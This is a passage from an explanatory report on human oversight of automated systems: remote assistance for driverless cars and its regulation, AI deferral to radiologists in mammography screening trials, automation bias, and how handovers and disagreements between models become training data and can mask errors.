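*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, March 2026) reports what Markey's staff found in the companies' replies. The main findings concern how often assistants help, where they work, what licences they hold and how long their messages take.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars receive help. Waymo said that the figure is a trade secret, that requests per mile have fallen, and that the raw number means little because most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility argued that companies' figures aren't comparable. Motional did report that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%.

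Waymo is right that a raw count of requests would be hard to interpret, but it could publish how many requests an assistant answers, how long the answers take and how often they are wrong. Without such numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 assistants are enough. Markey also asked Waymo to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. In a letter dated five weeks after the Austin incident, Waymo treated that information as confidential too.

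Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence rather than an American one. Markey's office considers this a risk because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo answers that it trains these assistants on the road rules where its cars drive, and that only its American staff handle collisions and other complex events. The objection has some force for a question like the one in Austin, because passing a stopped school bus is legal in many countries, although that assistant was in Michigan and the question was about what the picture showed rather than what the law required.

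The companies' figures for delay also varied. The table shows how long a message takes to travel one way between car and assistant, not counting the time the assistant needs to think.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 ms | Not reported |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
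| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not reported | Not reported |

Markey's office cites research that found a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit on delay for remote assistance. The companies reply that their assistants don't help with avoiding collisions, and if so, these delays matter little. At Waymo, using an assistant abroad adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, but the whole exchange takes several seconds, so the scene is more likely to change while the person is thinking than while the message is travelling.

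The office's final objection is that the Austin incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is justified, at least for advice about facts. The office also asks whether an out-of-date picture or an assistant without an American licence might explain the mistake. The first seems unlikely because the stop arms stayed out, and the second seems unlikely because of where the assistant was.

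The letters also describe how the companies try to keep assistants alert. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. Those at May Mobility work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo had its programme audited in 2025 by the inspection company TÜV SÜD, which confirmed that the programme followed the AVSC best practice. Such an audit can establish that a company trains its assistants properly and doesn't let them drive, but it doesn't measure how often their answers are right.

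### California's new law

California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists its main requirements:

- Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.
- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that may run at once.
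- They must immediately send a local technician when a car has crashed, is stuck or is blocking traffic. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it.
- During a fleetwide failure, they must tell local governments where their cars are and what condition they are in.
- They must keep records of crashes, obstructions, stuck cars and technicians' response times, and report them to the state every quarter.

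Cities and counties can also seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when a car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The law builds on rules that have applied since July 2026. Under those rules, a human operator must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message.

The rule on location and licences doesn't cover remote assistants, who do most of the remote work. An analysis by the California State Assembly distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, and the rule applies only to remote drivers, according to the CalMatters digest of the bill. Waymo could therefore keep its assistants in the Philippines. An earlier version would have required remote assistants as well as drivers to be in the United States and hold California licences, according to the office of Senator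 Cortese, who wrote the bill.

The earlier version also required one remote worker for every three cars, which amendments recorded by the California Legislature relaxed to one for every five. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 600 people on duty. Waymo had about 70, or one for every 43 cars. A fixed ratio would have prevented the queue in the example above, but most of the required workers would have had nothing to do on a normal day. Legal 500's account of the signed law does not include a ratio.

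The requirement for communications capacity comes closest to addressing the problem in San Francisco, but its effect will depend on how the state interprets it, because a network that can carry 1,000 sessions is little use if only 70 people are there to answer. The technicians and the duty to notify local governments should help clear the streets sooner once cars are stuck. The records that Legal 500 lists don't include the number of requests for assistance or the share of wrong answers, so the figures that Markey asked for may stay private.

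### Federal action

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate remote assistance. He was also working on a bill to regulate remote assistants' location, qualifications and delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Most of the federal steps since then that Legal 500 describes concern emergencies. On 8 July, NHTSA wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, and told them to make fixing this a priority. A bill introduced in August, H.R. 10033, would require a round-the-clock emergency hotline and a federal rule on how the vehicles must support emergency crews, but Congress is unlikely to act on it this session. In September, the Department of Transportation published a non-binding national strategy,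 in which it announced a first step towards performance standards for automated driving systems. Those standards could eventually cover how a car uses remote advice. NHTSA is also still dealing with the school bus violations, and in November it opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

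## What changes when an expert has time to review the case?

A car that asks for help has to do something sensible until the answer arrives, but a screening mammogram, an X-ray used to check for breast cancer in women without symptoms, can wait until a radiologist is free. Reaction time then hardly matters. The decision to hand over a scan depends mainly on whether the radiologist is more likely than the model to be right about it, and also on how many scans the radiologists have time to read.

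### Learning to defer

In selective prediction, a model abstains on its least confident cases, regardless of who will review them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so it would refer them to a doctor. But if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model's answer should stand. If the doctor knows a disease well, the model should refer more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

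They call their method learning to defer. For each case, the model produces a prediction and a value s, which is 1 if the case goes to the expert and 0 if the prediction stands. Training minimises the loss of the whole system:

total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss]

If the expert's loss is the same on every case, deferring to the expert amounts to ordinary selective prediction with a fixed penalty for abstaining. Real experts are better at some cases than others, so the training data have to include experts' decisions as well as the correct answers. In experiments with simulated experts, Madras and colleagues found that deferral made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even when the experts were biased or inconsistent.

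Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. The system should refer a case if

P(expert is right about this case) ≥ P(model is right about this case)

If a referral has a cost, this becomes the cost rule for alarms, except that the two chances of error are estimated for each case instead of averaged over all alarms.

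To train such a system, engineers add one more output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. On every training case, the loss function rewards a higher score for the right label. If the expert also got the case right, it rewards a higher score for "defer" too. Suppose that a scan has a 70% chance of being clear and a 30% chance of showing cancer, and that experts get such scans right 90% of the time. After ideal training, the outputs would be

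- "clear": 0.7 / 1.9 = 0.37
- "cancer": 0.3 / 1.9 = 0.16
- "defer": 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47

"Defer" has the highest score, so the scan goes to the expert.

Training both parts together also lets a small model use its limited capacity on the cases that experts get wrong, rather than on cases it will refer anyway. But Mozannar and Sontag's proof that training leads to the best rule assumes that the model can learn any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that, with real models, minimising this loss might not find a combination of model and expert that makes no errors, even if one is possible with the given type of network.

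### Which scans to refer

The error rates in this invented example are estimates for three scans.

| Scan | Model's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Errors avoided by referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | −0.05 |
| B | 25% | 5% | 0.20 |
| C | 10% | 8% | 0.02 |

The model is least confident about scan A, but referring it would raise the expected number of errors from 0.75 to 0.80. Referring scan B instead would lower it to 0.55. Scan C is worth referring only if the time an expert spends on a reading is valued at less than 0.02 errors.

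Radiologists' time is limited. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few experienced breast radiologists to keep up the recommended two readings of every mammogram. Suppose a clinic has 100 scans like A, 200 like B and 700 like C, and its radiologists have time to read only 150. Referring the 150 scans with the lowest confidence, which are all 100 A scans and 50 of the B scans, avoids 5 errors. Referring 150 B scans instead avoids 30.

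Sending the radiologists more scans than they can read properly can also reduce the number of errors they avoid. If they hurried through all 200 B scans and their error rate rose from 5% to 12%, they would avoid 26 errors instead of 30. A clinic can stay within its limit by raising the penalty assigned to each referral until the number of referrals fits the time available.

Better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number of referrals. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two versions of learning to defer on chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. Both reached an F1 score of 0.96 (1 is perfect), but the version that used uncertainty referred 36% of the patients, while the other referred 69%.

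### CoDoC

A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't retrain it to defer. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, an add-on that needs only the software's confidence score. Most of the researchers worked at Google or DeepMind.

1. Engineers collect past cases with the software's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.
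2. For each score, they estimate how often the software and the clinicians were right. They also choose how much weight to give to missed disease and to false alarms.
3. They find the range of scores in which the clinicians did better.
4. In use, CoDoC refers cases in that range to clinicians and lets the software's result stand for the others.

The second step smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which matters when there are few cases of disease to learn from. With small datasets, this worked better than searching directly for the best limits.

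The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two radiologists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose scans were cleared.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
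| Two radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

CoDoC referred cases to the same double reading that it was competing with. When set to reduce false alarms, it would have spared about 200 women an unnecessary recall for further tests and reduced the number of human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per scan. (The abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 21%.)

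The other setting is harder to judge. It would have found about 14 more cancers but recalled about 250 more healthy women. Dvijotham and colleagues counted its specificity as no worse than the radiologists' because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. The radiologists recalled only 3.9% of healthy women, so false alarms could more than double and still fall within that margin.

On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, CoDoC improved only three of five commercial products. For the two best products, the researchers let an extremely flexible version learn from the test answers, and even this hardly improved on the software alone, because the radiologists were too rarely right where those products' scores suggested doubt. A hospital can use this check to find out in advance whether referral by confidence has any chance of achieving what Gaube and colleagues call "synergy",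 where a human–AI team outperforms both its members.

All these results come from recorded cases, in which radiologists had read every scan as part of their normal work. Radiologists who received only the referred scans would see a much higher proportion of difficult ones, and might read them differently.

In a later British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography software on 9,266 current cases at 12 screening sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the software's threshold. The study did not test CoDoC, but a referral range based on the same kind of score might need resetting too.

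Other researchers have applied the same idea to CT scans of the liver. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%.

### The MASAI trial

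The strongest evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used software to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to standard reading by two radiologists.

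The software scored each woman's scans from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read scans scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the table, interval cancers are those that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years.

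| Measure | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that the software reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The interim recall rates are from *Augmentation or erosion*.

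MASAI mainly tested whether fewer readings would lead to more interval cancers. There were 82 with the software and 93 without it. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents it as fewer missed cancers. The trial's conclusion is that interval cancers were at most 18% more common with the software, within the 20% increase that the researchers had decided to accept.

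The higher sensitivity is firmer evidence, but it comes mostly from extra cancers found at screening. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Some of the extra cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them only exposes women to treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers slow-growing cancers unlikely to be the main explanation for the increase, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

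The trial's result may change with a new version of the software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, while a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. An update therefore changes which women get a second reader. Both versions gave about 55% of interval cancers a score below 10, so under MASAI's rule only one radiologist would read those scans.

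### The German PRAIM study

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the AI software used in the study. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to read it in Vara's viewer. The viewer tagged very unsuspicious scans as "normal" before the radiologist opened them. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists if they cleared a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious.

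Radiologists could choose which viewer to use, and some read the scans tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest. As a result, the groups with and without the software contained different mixes of scans, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. They adjusted for the software's rating and the pair of radiologists, and gave most weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group.

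| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The increase in cancers found appears both with and without the adjustment, although the adjustment makes it larger. The finding that recalls did not increase appears only with the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues checked their method with simulations and several alternative analyses, but MASAI's random assignment avoids the problem.

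Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become invasive, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was small enough to be due to chance. PRAIM therefore leaves more doubt than MASAI about how much the extra detections help patients.

### A model that questions the radiologist

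In *Arguing Machines*, a person settled disagreements between two models. PRAIM's safety net compares a model's result with a radiologist's reading and lets the radiologist reconsider. The radiologist first reads the scan without seeing where the software has found something suspicious. If the radiologist clears the scan but the software's score is above a high threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area. The radiologist then either changes the reading or rejects the alert.

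Among the 260,739 women in the software group, the safety net produced these results:

- The software rated 3,959 women's scans as highly suspicious.
- The alert appeared for 2,233 of them, after a radiologist had cleared the scan.
- Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts.
- These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists found one cancer for about every 11 alerts they saw, and the alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of women. An alarm that was wrong about ten times out of 11 would be of little use to a driver with three seconds left, but a radiologist can take another look. The median reading time for these scans was only 99 seconds.

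Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That may be too strong, because another radiologist also read each scan and might have found some. Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may also have pointed to real cancers, and the researchers planned two to three years of follow-up to find out.

### Triage, second reading and full deferral

These systems give the software different amounts of authority. In triage, as in MASAI, the software determines how much human attention a scan gets, but at least one radiologist reads every scan. In second reading, the software replaces one of the two radiologists. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, this arrangement detected 4% more cancers with 4% fewer recalls than standard double reading, according to Eisemann and colleagues. In full deferral, as in CoDoC, nobody reads the scans that the software does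 not refer to a clinician.

| Workflow | Human readings per scan | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Triage (MASAI) | One or two | Randomised trial |
| Second reading (ScreenTrustCAD) | One, plus discussion of suspicious scans | Prospective study |
| Safety net and "normal" tags (PRAIM) | Two, plus discussion of suspicious scans | Observational study |
| Full deferral (CoDoC) | None for the scans that the software keeps | Recorded cases |

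Full deferral would save the most work, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal", which made up 56.7% of the total. The software group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher and a recall rate 15% lower than the control group's.

Skipping the scans tagged "normal" would cut reading time by a smaller percentage than it cut the number of readings, because radiologists already read these scans quickly. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan with the tag and 67 seconds on any other. In the software group, where 59.4% of scans had the tag, skipping them would have saved about 46% of the reading time.

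Skipping them would also have meant missing 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers. That is a small share, but the count includes only cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. Any that both the software and the radiologists missed would be discovered only later, as with errors that two models share.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement would have been better. Unlike a driver's loss of vigilance, it can affect someone who is looking carefully at a scan and has plenty of time.

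It is especially harmful in deferral, because the referred cases are those in which the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a model refers 100 scans and would have misread 40 of them, while a radiologist working alone would misread 10. If the radiologist sees the model's answer and simply adopts it for a third of the scans, whether or not it is right, the expected number of errors doubles:

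1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 10 = 20

A hospital could avoid this by hiding the model's answer on referred scans until the radiologist has recorded a first reading.

PRAIM allows a rough check for automation bias in practice. The software rated every woman's scans but showed its ratings only to radiologists who used its viewer. The comparison below includes only scans that the software rated "normal", with rates calculated from the study's unadjusted counts.

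| Scans rated "normal" | At least one radiologist used the viewer | Neither used it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the rate in the last column, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers in the first group, but they found 20. Automation bias could explain this if the tag made them less inclined to look for faint signs of cancer, but recalls should then have fallen too, and they were slightly higher. The two groups also had different mixes of radiologists, and with so few cancers the difference may be due to chance. Even if the tags did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the 204 diagnoses that followed safety-net alerts would far outweigh them.

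Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing alerts only after the first reading limits automation bias. The high number of rejected alerts fits this claim, because radiologists who followed the software blindly would have accepted nearly all of them. But PRAIM had no comparison group that saw the alerts first, so it can't measure how much the order helps. ScreenTrustCAD went further by hiding the software's results from the radiologists during their readings, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

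People can also rely on software too little. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* notes that senior radiologists may put their own judgement ahead of the software's. Rejecting a correct alert is the opposite mistake from trusting a wrong "normal" tag, and a measure designed to prevent one could encourage the other.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

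Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. The EU delayed these duties in 2026, so they do not yet apply to medical devices. According to the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, oversight must aim to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and be proportionate to those risks and to the system's autonomy. It must take place while the system is in use, and the person responsible must be able to intervene, for example by stopping the system or overriding its output.

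Under the Act, the developer must decide which oversight measures are appropriate, and either build them into the product or describe them in its instructions. The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

A workflow like MASAI's or PRAIM's seems well suited to meeting these requirements, because a radiologist reads every scan and can overrule the software. Full deferral is harder to reconcile with them because nobody sees most of the results in time to override them, so a hospital would need another form of oversight for those scans. Gaube and colleagues describe one possible arrangement where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the model's performance. The Act contains few technical details, and according to Lauber-Rönsberg,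 lawyers have yet to settle the conditions under which oversight counts as effective.

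## How do handovers and disagreements become training data?

When a radiologist in the PRAIM study rejected one of the software's alerts, this left a record of the scan, the marked area and the radiologist's judgement that the area was harmless. A developer could train the next version of the software on these records. But some of the rejected alerts may have been right, and treating every rejection as correct would train the software to miss similar cases.

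Handovers in cars produce the same kind of training data, with the same weakness. Retraining on this data can keep later cars from repeating an error, but only if the error was recorded and someone labelled it correctly.

### One case, from alarm to release

Suppose low sun again washes out the lamps of a stopped school bus. The primary model outputs "signals off", a second model outputs "signals on", and the disagreement makes the car stop and request help. The path from that disagreement to a retrained model typically has eight steps.

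1. Save. The car keeps the last 30 seconds of sensor data in memory. When the trigger fires, it stores those 30 seconds and the next 10, along with both models' outputs, the software version, the reason for the alarm and the person's answer.
2. Remove duplicates. At 30 frames a second, the camera has taken 1,200 nearly identical pictures. Engineers keep a few and treat everything from this stop as one event.
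3. Label. A person replays the recording and marks the signals as on. A later frame may show the lamps clearly, so this person can often do better than someone who had to answer on the spot.
4. Find similar cases. One bus is too little to learn from, so engineers search old recordings for images with similar features. They can also send the fleet a new trigger, such as any large yellow vehicle in low sun.
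5. Retrain. Engineers mix the new cases with plenty of old data, because a network that trains only on new cases tends to get worse at the old ones.
6. Test. The new model has to handle low-sun buses that it did not train on, and also the cases that the old model got right.
7. Release. The company updates a few cars first, then the rest.
8. Watch again. The trigger stays on, and engineers look for the same error and for new ones.

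Testing can go wrong in two ways. If frames from the same stop appear in both the training and test data, the model may pass by recognising the street. An average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old model got 9,700 of 10,000 old cases right, and the new one corrects 80 of its errors but makes 50 new ones. Accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.3%, but an engineer still has to look at the 50 new errors, since some may be more dangerous than the ones it corrected.

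### Shadow mode

A new model can also run in shadow mode before it controls any cars. It receives live sensor data and produces outputs, but the car doesn't act on them. Software compares these outputs with the driver's actions or the active model's outputs, and saves data from the moments when they differ.

The best-known public account of this process is a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR. Tesla was training its cars to judge distance and speed from cameras without radar. It had written 221 triggers to find useful recordings in customers' cars. These fired when, for example, the camera and radar outputs conflicted, a detected object flickered, or the driver braked hard. Karpathy described seven rounds of running a model in shadow mode, collecting its failures and retraining it. This produced a million clips of about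 ten seconds each, or roughly 2,800 hours.

Shadow mode is a safe way to test a model on real roads, but it tests only the model's first response. Suppose the shadow model would have braked for a patch of shade while the driver drove on. The recording shows that braking was unnecessary, but not whether the car behind would have stopped in time, because that car never had to. Engineers need a simulator or a closed track to test that.

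The model isn't necessarily wrong when its output differs from the driver's action. The driver may have been speeding, or may have braked for a pedestrian who the model had correctly predicted would wait.

### Waymo's Critic

A driverless car has no human driver whose actions could serve as a comparison. Waymo uses a separate model, the Critic, to evaluate its driving software, which it calls the Driver. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the Critic identifies where the Driver could improve. A Simulator trains and tests the Driver in difficult situations. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an unofficial summary by kvynlim, adds that the Critic automatically flags weak driving by the driverless fleet and generates better alternatives.

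For the school bus, that could mean flagging the moment the car moved off and producing an alternative in which it waits until the stop arms fold. The Simulator could then vary the light, the traffic and the position of the children.

Driver, Simulator and Critic are all built on the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and an improvement to the shared model can help all three. It also makes shared errors more likely. If the foundation model can't distinguish lit lamps from unlit ones in low sun, the Critic may rate driving past the bus as good driving, and the Simulator may not reproduce the difference between lit and unlit lamps.

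The Critic can spend longer on a recording than the Driver had on the road, and it can use what happened later, such as a child stepping out from in front of the bus. How much this helps depends on the failure. Later frames may show what a distant object was, but they can't show the state of lamps that stayed washed out throughout the recording.

In an August post, Waymo (2026) argues that driving, simulation and evaluation should develop together under safety governance, and that it isn't enough to develop a driving system and then release it. That is sensible, but a company's own evaluation still needs to be compared with some evidence that its models did not produce.

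### Choosing what to label by disagreement

A fleet can record far more data than people can label. In active learning, the system selects which cases to have labelled, to improve the model as much as possible with each label. One long-established method, query by committee, trains several models and selects the cases on which they disagree most.

The invented example below shows why disagreement can be a better guide than low confidence. Five networks each estimate the probability that a bus's signals are on. Disagreement, in bits, is the entropy measure used earlier for ensembles.

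| Image | The five networks' estimates | Average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Selecting by low confidence would choose image A. But all five networks' predictions for it are equally uncertain, and the person labelling it may not be able to classify it either. In image B, some of the networks detect a useful feature that the others miss, so a label is more likely to improve them. Selecting by low confidence or by disagreement would miss image C, even if all five networks were wrong about it.

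Engineers also have to avoid selecting repeats. The 100 images with the most disagreement might all show the same bus, so engineers usually limit how many images can come from one event or choose images whose features differ.

In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020) compared this approach with manual selection for improving a detector's performance at night. The system chose the unlabelled night-time driving images on which an ensemble of models disagreed most, while experts separately chose images by hand. The ensemble's selection improved pedestrian detection by about three times as much as the experts' selection did, and bicycle detection by about 4.4 times as much.

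These are good results against a realistic baseline, since companies do select images by hand. But they are ratios of two gains, so a gain of 3 percentage points against 1 gives the same result as 0.3 against 0.1. They also measure whether labelled data improved a detector, not whether the detector's remaining errors set off an alarm.

### Learning from takeovers

Engineers can train on both parts of a takeover, what the machine did and what the person then did instead. The simplest method treats the driver's steering and braking as the right answer and trains the model to imitate them.

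Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2019) developed a version of this in *HG-DAgger*. A person supervises a learning system, takes control when its driving seems unsafe and gives control back once the car is safe again. The system then trains on the driver's actions during the takeover. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a real car. They also recorded how much an ensemble of networks disagreed when the person stepped in and used this to estimate which situations were risky for the system, so the same takeovers can help both to train a model and to decide when it should raise an alarm.

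*TakeAD* (2025) first trains a driving model to imitate an expert's takeovers, then trains it to prefer the expert's manoeuvre to the one that led to the takeover. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, this worked better than imitation alone. However, takeovers on real roads often lack the clear cause that simulated ones have.

The timing of real takeovers also makes them harder to use as training data. If a driver takes 2 seconds to notice the car drifting and turn the wheel, engineers who mark only the last half-second before the takeover as bad will miss the start of the error. The driver's first inputs may be poor examples, because people who take over late often brake or steer too hard. A model that imitates everything after the takeover would learn the overreaction along with the recovery.

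#### Takeovers for comfort

Drivers take over when the car makes an error, but also when they want a different lane, find the car too slow or have reached their exit. Suppose 1,000 takeovers include 700 for reasons like these, 200 in which the driver was nervous but the car was handling the situation, and 100 that followed real errors. If engineers train on all of them as corrections, 90% of the examples will reflect drivers' preferences or nervousness. That may make the ride more pleasant, but it could also make the car hesitate where it used to drive correctly.

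Engineers can ask the driver to briefly explain a takeover, or use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it. kvynlim mentions such "what if" analysis as one use of Waymo's Simulator. If the simulated car continues safely, the takeover was probably unnecessary.

This check is weak when perception has failed. If the primary model missed a pedestrian and the simulator rebuilds the scene from that model's output, the simulated street has no pedestrian. The simulated car drives on safely, so the most valuable takeover in the set looks like the driver's mistake. Somebody therefore has to check the raw recording before trusting the simulation.

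### What the saved cases distort

Triggers save only the failures they detect. If the model is confidently wrong when the car passes a bus and nobody on board intervenes, there may be no recording to learn from. Adding more cars doesn't solve this, since they carry the same triggers and miss the same kinds of failure.

Saved cases may also have wrong labels. If a system used remote assistants' answers as labels, the wrong "No" in Austin would label the bus's signals inactive, even though its lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended. If the system kept 30 frames from the stop and copied the answer to each, it would create 30 wrong examples from one mistake. The NTSB notes that the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. That footage could correct the label, but only if the company obtained it and checked the answer against it.

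Rare cases also become too common in the training data, because collecting them is the whole purpose of a trigger. Suppose that 10% of the buses a car meets have their signals on, but 50% of those in the training data do. The model's probabilities will then be too high for the road. If the selection depended only on whether the signals were on, engineers can correct the odds, where odds are p / (1 − p):

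road odds = model's odds × (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.5 / 0.5)

An output of 90% has odds of 9:1. The correction reduces them to 1:1, so the real probability is only 50%. For a school bus, using the uncorrected figure only makes the car wait too often. The same distortion in a model that detects motorway obstacles could make the car brake unnecessarily at 65 mph.

The formula stops working when the trigger also selects difficult images more often, which it usually does. Engineers then need a sample of ordinary driving to measure how far off the probabilities are. They can still train on many rare cases, as long as they don't use those cases to estimate how often errors occur.

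### Less disagreement without fewer errors

Training both models on the same saved cases can produce the most misleading result. In an earlier example, the primary and second models each misread one bus in 1,000, with an error correlation of 0.6. Out of a million buses, each model misreads 1,000, and both misread the same 600. The alarm goes off for the other 800 misread buses, which only one model gets wrong.

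Suppose a person labels these 800 cases and gets 95% of them right. Both models then learn to reproduce the person's answers on this kind of case and do not otherwise change. The results on the next million similar buses would be as follows.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 998,600 | 999,360 |
| Only the primary model wrong | 400 | 0 |
| Only the second model wrong | 400 | 0 |
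| Both models wrong | 600 | 640 |
| Alarms | 800 | 0 |

The primary model now makes 640 errors instead of 1,000. But none of the remaining errors sets off an alarm, so a company that measured progress by disagreement would believe it had eliminated the problem.

Retraining did not reduce the whole system's total errors, counting the person's. Before retraining, the person handled the 800 alarms and made 40 mistakes, which together with the 600 shared errors came to 640. The total after retraining was also 640. Retraining avoided 800 handovers, which may make it well worth doing, but it only transferred the person's answers into the models and corrected none of the errors that oversight was missing.

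In real retraining, learning about 800 difficult buses may also help with some of the 600 that both models misread, and neither model will learn all 800 perfectly. Still, disagreement can fall because both models became right or because both became wrong, and engineers can't tell which from the number of alarms.

### Audits and separate critics

The direct remedy is to label some cases that no trigger selected. If engineers draw these cases at random from all driving, they get an unbiased estimate of the errors their triggers miss.

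Random audits need large samples when errors are rare. With 640 errors in a million buses, a random sample of 1,000 buses has a 53% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 5,000 would contain at least one about 96% of the time, but it is hard to tell what is wrong from one or two errors.

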